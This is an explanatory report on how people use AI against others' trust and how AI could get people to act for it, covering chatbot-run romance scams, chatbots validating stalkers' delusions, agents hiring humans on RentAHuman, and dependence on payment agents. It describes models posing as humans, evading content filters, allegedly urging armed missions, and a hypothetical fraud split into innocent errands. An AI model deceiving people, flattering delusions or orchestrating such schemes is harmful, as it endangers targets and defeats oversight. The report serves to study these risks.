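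Anthropic still keeps adverts out of Claude, though people in the advertising industry doubt that this will last now that it is a public company. In Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*, the advertising expert Shirley Marschall notes that Anthropic still plans features to help people find and buy products. She expects that once an agent recommends products, retailers will pay to be included. That would be a bigger change than an advert under an answer, because the payment could affect the advice itself. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that users can't correct for influence they can't perceive, such as the way an assistant frames a choice. Someone who sees an advert for a fund can ask who paid for it, but she won't know to ask about a fund that the assistant left out.

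## How do people use AI to exploit someone else's trust?

When a scammer or an abusive partner uses a chatbot against someone, the target may not know that a chatbot is involved. She may see only messages from a charming new friend, or a "psychological report" that her ex-boyfriend has sent to her boss. The best research is on romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court someone online and then talk them into a fake investment. The evidence on abuse by partners comes mostly from lawsuits, journalism and charities' casework, which can't show how common such abuse is.

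### Hook, line and sinker

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, divide the scam into three stages.

In the *hook*, workers contact huge numbers of strangers, often with a text that seems to have gone to a wrong number. They find out each person's age, job, family situation and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They move the others to an encrypted app, where the dating site or social network can't monitor the conversation.

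In the *line*, a worker builds trust over weeks or months. He messages the target every day, shares the target's interests and plays a character who is usually attractive and rich. One survivor of a compound in Myanmar played a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because few men would ask for details. The character brings up investing only gradually, as something she could teach the target.

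In the *sinker*, a senior operator takes over and persuades the victim to put money into a fake trading platform. The platform shows early profits and often allows a small withdrawal, which makes it look real. The operator then presses for larger sums. If the victim tries to withdraw his money, the platform displays a made-up fee or error. This resembles coercion because he seems to face losing everything unless he pays the fee, but he pays only because he doesn't know the money is already gone.

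Most of the work is conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, while the other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. This split makes sense because most targets never pay and those who do pay need weeks of chat first, whereas extraction is short. Other divisions may differ, but scripted chat is an obvious job to give to a language model.

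Many of the workers are victims too. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil answered an advert for tourism jobs in Thailand, and armed men took him to a compound in Myanmar. There he had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella, according to CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love*, which reports on an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons.

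### What scam workers use AI for

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, but 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In late 2024 the researchers began asking about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies that fitted the conversation so far.

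Fewer than 35% described attempts to go further, such as having one worker use AI to answer several targets at once. Nobody reported an AI handling the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the AI.

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so 34 out of 34 doesn't mean that every scam compound uses ChatGPT. But the AP also found that scammers used two software packages built partly on American models, chiefly ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. WTOP News' *Takeaways from AP/’FRONTLINE’ investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026) reports that the software can generate replies, work in dozens of languages and track employees' performance. Scammers who bought it took in tens of millions of dollars, though it also has legitimate uses.

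Koorimannil's records show that he used one of these packages to target about 50,000 people in a month. He told the AP that "everyone is a robot there," and he mostly pasted in replies from scripts his bosses had generated.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build trust without a human writing the messages. They asked 22 volunteers to chat with two strangers on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger was a person from the lead researcher's university with six hours' training, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers thought both were people. Both followed a seven-day plan that drew on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

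The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection, and was not statistically significant for reliability. Volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one volunteer called its companionship "almost addictive".

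Some volunteers briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. When the agent forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful and the conversation went on. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but the question may also have been fairly easy because there were only two candidates.

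The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks. Of the 22 people, about ten did what the AI asked and about four did what the human asked. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if those four also did what the AI asked, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. Another ten people dropped out for lack of time or interest, so the volunteers who finished may have been the ones who enjoyed the chats. The partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful.

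A bigger problem is that the human partners were doing the chats as part of their normal jobs, although Zee News' *प्यार के नाम पर AI का नया जाल!*, a Hindi report on the study, describes them as real scammers. A real scammer may have months of practice and may fear a beating if he fails. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and the experiment doesn't show that an AI would outperform a real scammer.

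Installing a free app is also easy to undo. Someone might do it for a friend they met a week ago and still refuse to send that friend £50, so 46% is not an estimate of how many people would lose money. On the other hand, the volunteers were mostly well educated and probably more familiar with technology than many victims, and real scammers have much longer than a week.

I think the most important result is that the agent kept up a false identity for seven days and people liked it. An AI that is only about as good as the workers would still be useful to a crime syndicate if it were cheaper.

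Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the agent used for summaries and as a backup, are now old models. Later experiments on newer models, such as the one with sponsored books, have found large effects on people's choices, but those conversations were short and the shoppers knew they were using a chatbot. Newer models can probably sustain a friendship at least as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. They may also be more likely to refuse to deceive someone, but that would matter less to a scammer who can switch to a different model.

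### Why content filters missed the scam

Gressel and colleagues also checked whether AI companies' safeguards would interfere. When instructed to pose as humans, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet denied being an AI in all 300 tests.

The researchers then tried three content filters, which developers use to detect harmful text. They ran each filter on 250 artificial conversations of each type. The table shows the share each filter flagged.

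| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the three filters detected the romance-baiting. OpenAI's filter flagged some of the conversations, but for the wrong reasons. For example, it classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The other two filters' flags were also mistakes.

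Llama Guard did well on tax scams because they contain threats and urgent demands. Romance-baiting conversations instead contain compliments and questions about the target's day, so a filter strict enough to catch these messages one at a time would also flag many people who were just flirting.

The test covered only the first two stages of the scam, where there is least to detect. Two of the filters are designed to detect toxic or hateful language, so they were unlikely to catch fraud. AI companies can check for other signs, such as whether one account is courting hundreds of people at once. After the AP shared its findings, OpenAI banned three accounts that had supported scams. In a statement quoted by Zee News, Anthropic said its policies forbid fraud and impersonation and that it was working on further safeguards.

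### Do people still take the money?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that extraction always went to senior staff. A careless reply can waste weeks of work, and the operator has to improvise when a victim hesitates. The senior staff also manage the fake platform and launder the proceeds. Automating extraction would also save less, because so few workers do it. The researchers expected AI to take over more of the first two stages while people continued to handle extraction.

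Reports from 2026 don't show this changing yet, although AI has become more involved in the financial side of scams. In February, OpenAI described a partly automated scam that targeted men in Indonesia. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), the scammers advertised a fake dating service and led the men through "missions" that required larger and larger payments. ChatGPT helped write internal reports with a projected payout for each man. It also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, so people were clearly still running the scam. The scammers claimed to make thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify.

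The AP's investigation, published in June, reports that many cybersecurity experts fear fully automated scams will soon be common, but the scam workers it describes were still pasting in messages by hand.

Cost may not hold automation back for long. The security company Tenable points out in NCNONLINE's *Digital Gold for Predators* (2026) that scammers can use free open-weight models, such as China's DeepSeek and Qwen, without an AI company watching. Gressel and colleagues' insiders said their bosses had banned Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, but that is less of a worry when the model runs on the scammer's own computer. Tenable sells security products, so it has some interest in making the threat sound serious, though this point doesn't depend on its word.

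### How much of the loss is due to AI?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimates that scams cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, according to the AP. Romance-baiting usually ends in an investment scam, and Tenable cites an FTC figure of $5.7 billion for that category in the same year. Neither figure separates scams that used AI from those that didn't.

It would be difficult to separate scams that use AI from those that don't, because victims often can't tell. Chris Colocousis, a divorced man in his 60s, lost $400,000 that he thought he was investing with the help of a woman called Eliza, whom he had seen on a video call. In WTOP News' *Two victims on opposite sides of the global scam industry* (2026), he says he doesn't know whether he was talking to her or to ChatGPT, so he would have to guess on a form that asked whether the scammer had used AI.

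Even a complete record of who used AI wouldn't show how much money people lost because of it. Suppose a worker used ChatGPT to translate every message to a man who then lost $50,000. The man might have lost the same amount if the compound would otherwise have used a bilingual worker, or nothing if nobody there spoke his language. The same problem applies to the tens of millions of dollars that went to buyers of the scam software, since some of them were presumably successful scammers before they bought it.

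### Partners who already have trust

An abusive partner is already close to his victim, and may know her passwords, her friends and what she is ashamed of. Research on abuse and technology has found that he can do a lot of harm with ordinary devices. The Conversation's *Even before deepfakes, tech was a tool of abuse and control* describes a woman, interviewed by a researcher in 2019, whose partner rang and video-called her constantly when she was out. When she switched her phone off, he bombarded her friends instead. She became too embarrassed to make plans and stopped going out.

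A controlling man who wants to know where his partner is will usually say that he loves her or is worried about her. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a theory that such caring explanations make control harder to recognise. He could use a chatbot to help write them, to decide what her messages "really" mean, or to build a case against her.

The British charity Refuge has seen abusers use AI to impersonate people and tamper with digital evidence. Its most complex technology-abuse cases involved 829 women in the last three months of 2025, a rise of 62%, according to The News International's *Abusers increasingly use AI and smart devices to control victims, charity warns*. But those cases involve all kinds of technology, including smartwatches and home heating systems, so the rise can't be attributed to AI.

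In *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, a woman told Harrison Dupré that her fiancé, who had been using ChatGPT for work, turned to it for "therapy" when the couple were having problems in 2024. Soon he was spending hours a day telling it what she had said and done. ChatGPT wrote that she had personality disorders and was hiding her real feelings behind coded language. He sent her screenshots and asked why it would write such things if they weren't true.

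She couldn't easily answer that, because he treated ChatGPT as an independent expert even though it had only his account of her. Anything she said in her own defence could go back into the chat as further evidence. She says he also became violent. After he moved out, he posted videos accusing her of abuse, published sexual images of her and named her teenage children. She says he had never been abusive before and, as far as she knew, had no history of delusions.

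Harrison Dupré found at least ten cases in which a chatbot had fed someone's fixation on a real person. Not all the targets were the users' partners, and some of the users seem to have been seriously ill. About one woman in five and one man in ten experience stalking at some point, and many people use chatbots, so many stalkers will use them too. Ten cases therefore can't show that chatbots have made stalking more common, but they suggest how a chatbot could make it worse. Alan Underwood, a psychologist at Britain's National Stalking Clinic, says chatbots give stalkers an outlet with very little risk of rejection or challenge. A friend who heard the same complaint every night for months would probably object.

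### The woman who reported her stalker to OpenAI

On 9 April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Unless another source is named, what follows is her account in the complaint her lawyers filed, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. GPT-4o allegedly agreed and told him that powerful people were watching him. In July 2025, Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, and he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

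He also used ChatGPT to analyse their break-up. It produced dozens of reports, written like clinical assessments, that described her attempts to get him help as abuse. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Another supposedly followed a citation style that doesn't exist. He sent material like this to her family, friends, managers and business contacts.

OpenAI had a chance to stop him in August 2025, when it shut down his account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised. He soon emailed the company a link to one of the reports about Doe, which gave her full name. On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more.

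His messages then turned into threats. In one voicemail he warned her that she might not walk away with her "legs intact". Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but ordered his release in April because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

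The complaint has much stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Doe has the reports and the emails, so she should easily be able to establish what he sent her and what OpenAI wrote back. But she had no direct access to his chats, according to a footnote. Her claims about what ChatGPT told him rest on the documents he sent, his own descriptions and how he changed. That evidence can't show how hard he had to push to get the reports, or how often ChatGPT disagreed with him. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his death threats, but its specific example is that he used ChatGPT to encode one, which is not the same as ChatGPT encouraging it.

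The chat logs could settle much of this. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to give them to Doe's lawyers within four days and to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the email Doe sent in November, unless the company meant something narrower by "the situation", such as the man's release. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) includes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

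Among other things, Doe wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic reports on identifiable people. This would have made her ex-boyfriend's campaign harder, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a chatbot to give someone's former girlfriend an integrity score. A broader ban on judging someone's partner would do more harm, because victims of abuse also ask chatbots for help understanding what is happening to them.

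A chatbot that sees only one person's messages often can't tell which person in a relationship is the abuser. In another lawsuit against OpenAI, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's mistrust of him and helped her plan to poison him. She allegedly presented her questions about poison as self-protection, in case he tried to poison her, and a woman who really feared her husband might have asked much the same questions. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*.

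## Can an AI get people to act on its behalf?

There is much better evidence that an AI can get people to do things than that it has used them for its own goals. AI systems can already hire strangers for small jobs, and a father alleges that a chatbot sent his son on armed missions without paying him. But people seem to have initiated most of the jobs, and the missions had no obvious purpose.

An AI can get a person to act on its behalf by paying them, persuading them or deceiving them about what a task is for. A paid worker will usually stop when the payments stop. Someone who believes in the cause may continue unpaid, so freezing the AI's bank account wouldn't stop him. A deceived helper might refuse at once if she knew what her task was part of. These routes can overlap, as when a paid worker doesn't know what the job is for.

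### Jobs on RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a website where AI agents could hire people. A client posts a task, chooses an applicant and pays the site, which holds the money in escrow until the client approves proof of the work, such as a photograph. Software can carry out all of the client's steps without using the web page.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analysed the 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. Clients had posted 204 of them through the website. The other 99 (32.7%) came through software connections, using either an access key or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside services. The median price was $25 per worker.

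Some of the jobs were merely odd. An account called Clawdia posted a job to hand a man a cold drink at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30, and one called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for a robot body design. The researchers sorted the more worrying posts into six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Posts | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
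| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as a software engineer in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Taking photographs tagged with their location |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 people |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through someone's link |

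These categories are broad. The researchers marked the drink delivery as relevant to security, but the full post, quoted in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), makes clear that the drink was for the agent's own user. They also counted calls to ask a public library about its opening hours as reconnaissance. Their six counts add up to 35, but elsewhere they give a total of 51 abusive posts. Abusive posts therefore make up between 12% and 17% of all posts, compared with roughly 30% in earlier studies of Freelancer.com, an ordinary site where people hire each other. The studies may have used different definitions, but job sites evidently attract fraud even without AI clients.

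Very few of the jobs led to a recorded hire. Workers had filled 295 of the 12,049 places on offer, or about 2.4%, and a table in the paper gives an even lower share of 0.8%. The paper's text says that 97.4% of the 303 posts were wholly or partly filled, which can't be right, because 168 were still open and clients had cancelled another 50. That figure seems to come from dividing the number of filled places by the number of posts, although a single post can offer hundreds of places.

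Plenty of people were willing to do the work. The median post drew 29 applications, and the one about passcodes drew 79. But clients hired very few of the applicants, at least officially. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients often get work without paying this way. That is possible, but one trial is weak evidence, and some clients may have closed a job because they were only trying out the site.

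### Who was doing the hiring?

A post from a programmatic channel doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire someone. A person can write a short script that posts 20 jobs, or can use an AI assistant and approve each post. Mehta and Deshkumar found several signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds and accounts that reused nearly identical text. But a script with no AI could leave the same traces.

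The researchers also point to a set of posts that told workers to send their results to an address beginning 127.0.0.1. They take this as a sign that software was collecting the answers. However, that address always refers to the computer using it, so workers who followed the instruction would have sent their results to their own machines. Software may well have written these posts, but it looks as if nobody checked that the system worked.

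The 32.7% could also be too low, because an agent that controls a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor to the site. Workers had no good way to tell whether a post came from a person or an agent. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posts as coming from a human, including all 99 from programmatic channels.

By the end of May, the labels had become a little more varied. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. It found 676 labelled as human, 72 linked to an agent or bot, and 31 labelled "other". The share linked to agents, 9%, isn't comparable with the earlier 32.7%, because this study counted labels and the earlier one counted channels. Users or the site choose the labels, and outsiders can't verify them. Clients had already cancelled 404 of the listings.

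Three-quarters of the listings linked to agents involved tasks in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled human. This is what one would expect if software were hiring people to do what it can't do without a body, but the 72 agent-linked listings came from only 20 named clients, and 30 of the listings were for one type of work, field research. YeckehZaare treats the broader pattern as a hypothesis. A firmer finding is that 31% of all the listings asked for proof that identified the worker. Those workers often couldn't find out who or what was asking for it.

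RentAHuman was still running in December 2026, when its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) put the figure at about 392,000 in February. The number of profiles is a poor measure of activity because it doesn't show how many people have earned anything, as Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out. YeckehZaare checked two similar sites in August and found four job posts on one and none on the other.

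In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. That autumn, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 through the site to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Weiler had placed the order himself, without an AI choosing to hire anyone.

Some examples of AI clients are more convincing. Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, describes a man who tried working through the site and was put off by his AI employer's constant messages. Mehta and Deshkumar also found seven posts for software and design work that seemed to come from an assistant inside a programmer's code editor, possibly without the programmer's knowledge. If so, an AI was hiring people on its own initiative, but only to finish a job that someone had given it.

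### Missions without pay

An AI can also persuade people to act without using a job site. The most serious allegation of such persuasion concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who died by suicide in October 2025. His father is suing Google and its parent company, Alphabet. This account of the complaint's allegations comes from the Indian newspaper Mint.

Gavalas began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. Within weeks he believed it was conscious and was his wife. On 29 September, Gemini allegedly sent him, carrying knives and tactical gear, to a place near an airport's cargo hub. It told him a truck carrying a humanoid robot would arrive there, and encouraged him to intercept the truck and stage an accident that would leave no witnesses. He drove for more than 90 minutes, but no truck came. Gemini then told him federal agents were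 investigating him. When he sent it a photograph of a number plate, it claimed to have looked it up and found that it belonged to a surveillance vehicle. He died three days after the drive.

Google disputes the allegations. It says Gemini repeatedly made clear that it was an AI and referred Gavalas to crisis resources, but acknowledges that AI models are not perfect. According to the complaint, the conversations never triggered Google's self-harm detection systems. Both statements could be true, since a chatbot can mention a helpline without alerting anyone at the company. The full chat logs should show how often Gemini broke off from the story and how much of it Gavalas supplied.

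If the complaint is accurate, a chatbot got a man to travel, armed, to a place where he might have killed someone, and did so without offering him money. That would make him a human agent of an AI in the sense used here, but it wouldn't show that Gemini was pursuing a plan. There was apparently no robot to intercept, and it is hard to see who would have gained from the attack. The father attributes what happened to Google designing Gemini to keep users immersed in a story whatever the consequences. A system that continues whatever story it is in can produce orders that serve no plan, and those orders are just as dangerous to a person who believes them.

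In an earlier British case, the plan seems to have started with the user. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a mental illness, told a companion on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The companion called the plan wise and told him he could do it. Police later arrested him while he was carrying a crossbow. The case shows, as Krook argues, that a chatbot can encourage a crime. But Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* notes that, according to the sentencing judge, Chail already intended to kill before those conversations began. He was looking for support for his own plan, so calling him the chatbot's agent would be misleading.

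The question of who started it also applies when people campaign for an AI model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested until the company restored the older model for paying customers. Some people have wondered whether the model had in effect recruited its own defenders, but there are more ordinary explanations. Customers often complain when a company withdraws something they like, and many users had got used to GPT-4o's manner or built their work around it. Others had lost something like a friend, as Replika's users had in 2023.

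A protester is the model's agent only if she is carrying out its requests. She fits that description much more clearly if the model told her it was afraid of being shut down and suggested a petition than if she asked it to help write one, because then it was working for her. The petition could look the same in both cases, so a researcher would need the conversations that came before it.

### Errands that add up to a fraud

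People don't need to believe in anything to help an AI if the task seems ordinary. Krook argues that an AI agent could break a crime into small legal jobs and give each to a different worker who wouldn't know what the others were doing. His main example is preparing a terrorist attack. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a JURIST commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives a hypothetical example of someone who wants to know where a particular person goes each day. One worker notes when she leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address she visits in the afternoon, and a third records which car is parked outside a house at night.

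The method could also work for fraud. Suppose the saver is suspicious of her nephew's fake fund adviser because she has never met anyone from the adviser's invented firm. The nephew tells an AI agent to fix this, and it hires three people:

- a courier, for £15, to bring a printed welcome pack to her door;
- a student, for £12, to ring her and confirm the time of an appointment;
- a temporary receptionist, for £40, to sit in a rented office for an hour and show her to a room with a screen, where the "adviser" appears by video.

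All three are doing normal work and believe they are helping a small business, and none of them knowingly lies. But the saver has now held the firm's brochure, spoken to its staff and visited its office, so she has much better reasons to think it exists. A chatbot can't produce this kind of evidence by itself, but the agent bought it for £67 plus the cost of the room.

The nephew does know the whole plan, and the agent's logs and payment records contain it. If one account posted all three jobs, the job site has a record of them too. The saver has met or spoken to every worker, so once she realises her money is gone, she can describe all of them to the police. Splitting the work would hide more in JURIST's example, where the target may never notice any of the people watching her.

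The plan could also fail for practical reasons. If each worker has an 80% chance of turning up on time and doing the job properly, all three will do so only about half the time. An empty reception desk would probably make the saver more suspicious than no office at all. The agent could hire spare workers, but that would cost more, and the workers might talk to each other. A receptionist who knows nothing about the firm also can't say much when a nervous customer asks how long it has been there.

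Human criminals can divide up work in the same way, and Krook compares his AI mastermind to the planner in a heist film. An AI would mainly reduce the effort involved, because an agent could write the instructions, choose the workers, answer their questions and check the results for hundreds of small jobs at once. Job sites would also have trouble detecting such a scheme. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven screening rules caught posts with obvious warning signs, such as shared passwords or requests to move the conversation to WhatsApp, but an ordinary advertisement for a courier would not trigger them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents, recommends that filters consider combinations of harmless-looking steps, which is possible only if the site can identify which steps belong together.

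Neither Krook nor JURIST cites a real case in which an AI split a plan among unsuspecting people. Some tasks posted on RentAHuman could be parts of such a plan. For example, one client wanted a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person. But it's impossible to tell from a post alone whether the task was part of a larger plan, and Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't see private messages between clients and workers.

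In the closest documented case, people deceived an AI into acting for them, not the other way round. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a few. According to Help Net Security, they pretended to be a security firm testing defences and divided the attack into steps that looked innocent. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. So splitting up a task can get past a helper's objections, at least when the helper is an AI.

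### Can everyone involved be innocent?

English law has long dealt with people who unknowingly help commit a crime. In one old case that Krook describes, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, not knowing it was poisoned. The child died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the law treated the husband as if he had given the child the apple himself.

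The nephew is in the husband's position. He meant to defraud his aunt, so he should be guilty even though he worked through an AI and three strangers. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody meant to commit a crime. Suppose the owner of a real investment fund tells an agent to attract more savings, and the agent invents a local branch and hires the same three people to make it look real. The workers are innocent, the owner didn't ask for a fraud, and software can't be guilty under the law. Krook calls this a responsibility gap.

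The gap in liability is real but narrower than Krook's figures suggest. He counts the user, the AI, the developer and the worker separately in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. Liability is clear in one, depends on what a person knew or intended in ten, and is absent in nine. Five of those nine are for the AI itself, which can't be guilty in any of the scenarios. Another is for a user whom the police can't identify, which is more a problem of detection than of law.

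The fund's owner also can no longer claim ignorance once a customer complains to him about the fake branch. RentAHuman's terms already make clients responsible for what their agents do, according to Clubic, although a contract can't make someone guilty of a crime. Workers who suspect something is wrong and deliberately avoid asking may also lose their protection.

Krook would go further and make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so they could be guilty without intending harm. This seems fairer to the person who set up the agent than to the courier. Krook himself warns that when a user has hidden his identity, the police may be tempted to pursue the worker because they can find nobody else.

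## What power does an AI gain by controlling money, work or secrets?

A courier who earns £15 from an AI agent can ignore its next message. Someone whose wages, rent and bills all pass through an agent would find that much harder, even if it never threatens her. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if she highly values what A supplies, and less if she can get it elsewhere.

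Emerson defined one party's power over another as how much of the other's resistance it could overcome, so a party can have power without using it or intending to. This makes the idea easier to apply to software than most accounts of manipulation or coercion. Dependence is also mutual. A company that runs a payment agent needs its customers' fees, but losing one customer in a million will barely affect it. Customers can improve their position by acting together, as ChatGPT's users did when they got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

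### What it costs to refuse

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each earn £3,000 a month and spend £2,400. They let the same agent manage the account their wages go into and pay their rent and bills. Ruth also keeps £7,200, or three months' expenses, in a separate account that the agent can't access. Daniel has no other money.

The agent then moves them both to a plan that costs £40 more a month. They can refuse only by leaving the service, and it takes a month to give a new account number to their employers, landlords and everyone else. In this example, they can't use the wages paid during that month until it is over.

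| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Money outside the agent's control | £7,200 | Nothing |
| Needed for the month | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Where it comes from | Her separate account | A payday loan |
| Cost of refusing | About £8 in lost interest, at 4% a year | £576, at 0.8% a day for 30 days |
| When refusing pays for itself | In the first month | After more than 14 months |

This is the highest daily rate that British payday lenders may charge. Daniel might do worse than £576, because a lender could turn him down and he would then miss his rent.

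Ruth will probably leave, but Daniel will probably pay the £40. He can work out what he would lose by refusing, even though nobody has threatened him. The agent may have announced the new plan politely, and the month's delay is only the time it takes to change accounts. He may also hesitate to query an odd charge or reject the agent's advice. Experiments on persuading people about investments leave out this pressure, because participants could ignore the chatbot without losing anything.

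Ruth has an advantage because the agent doesn't control her savings. If she let it manage them too, perhaps for a better interest rate, she would still have £7,200 but would be in Daniel's position. Her savings also protect her for only three months, so she would lose that protection if a dispute over her wages lasted longer.

Daniel might be able to refuse even without savings. If he could switch accounts in two days, a loan of £2,400 would cost him about £38, and he would still be better off in the first month. Rules that make switching quick could therefore reduce an agent's power over people without savings.

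### How economic abuse keeps people from leaving

Abusive partners have long used money to make leaving harder. In 2008, Adrienne Adams and colleagues published a scale for measuring economic abuse. Research that builds on their work usually distinguishes three forms:

- **Control** limits what the victim can do with money, for example by keeping her wages and giving her an allowance.
- **Exploitation** uses up her money or credit, for example by running up debts in her name. (This is narrower than exploitation in the general sense of taking unfair advantage.)
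- **Sabotage** stops her earning, for example by hiding her car keys before a job interview.

All three increase the abuser's power by reducing the victim's alternatives. Suppose Ruth had an abusive partner. He could take the password to her separate account, or spend her £7,200 in savings. She saves £600 a month, so replacing the money would take her a year. If he also made her miss enough shifts to cut her wages by £300 a month, it would take two years.

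Adams, Littwin and Javorka (2020) surveyed 1,823 women who had called the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. Just over half reported coerced debt, meaning debt that a partner had created in their name through fraud or pressure. Nearly three-quarters said they had stayed with a controlling partner longer than they wanted because they worried about supporting themselves or their children. This suggests that money is a common reason for staying, though the figures don't describe relationships in general because all of these women had sought help.

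An agent could have similar effects by mistake. It might lock an account after misreading a payment, buy something its user didn't want, or turn down a shift because her calendar looked full. Economic abuse means doing such things to gain power over someone, so a series of errors wouldn't be economic abuse, but it would still leave the user with less money and fewer ways to manage without the agent.

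The more obvious danger is that an abusive partner controls the agent. If he holds the main login to the couple's shared agent, he can have it report each of his partner's purchases and refuse those he dislikes. He wouldn't need to ask for receipts, and the refusals would seem to come from the software.

### Who can take back control of the money?

The user can usually revoke a payment agent's authority. With ChatGPT Wallet, she can refuse each purchase, and with Wirex's Navoka, which spends from its own account, she can freeze the card. Freezing the card stops future payments but doesn't recover money already spent. If Daniel's agent pays all his bills, he can't freeze its spending for long without falling behind on them. Ruth has the same right to freeze the card and can do so without falling behind.

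The company that runs the agent can also suspend it, and the bank behind the account can refuse payments. These controls protect users from a faulty agent, but they also give the company some power over users, because a mistaken suspension could leave someone like Daniel unable to pay his rent. In practice, much of an agent's apparent power belongs to whoever sets its instructions and can switch it off.

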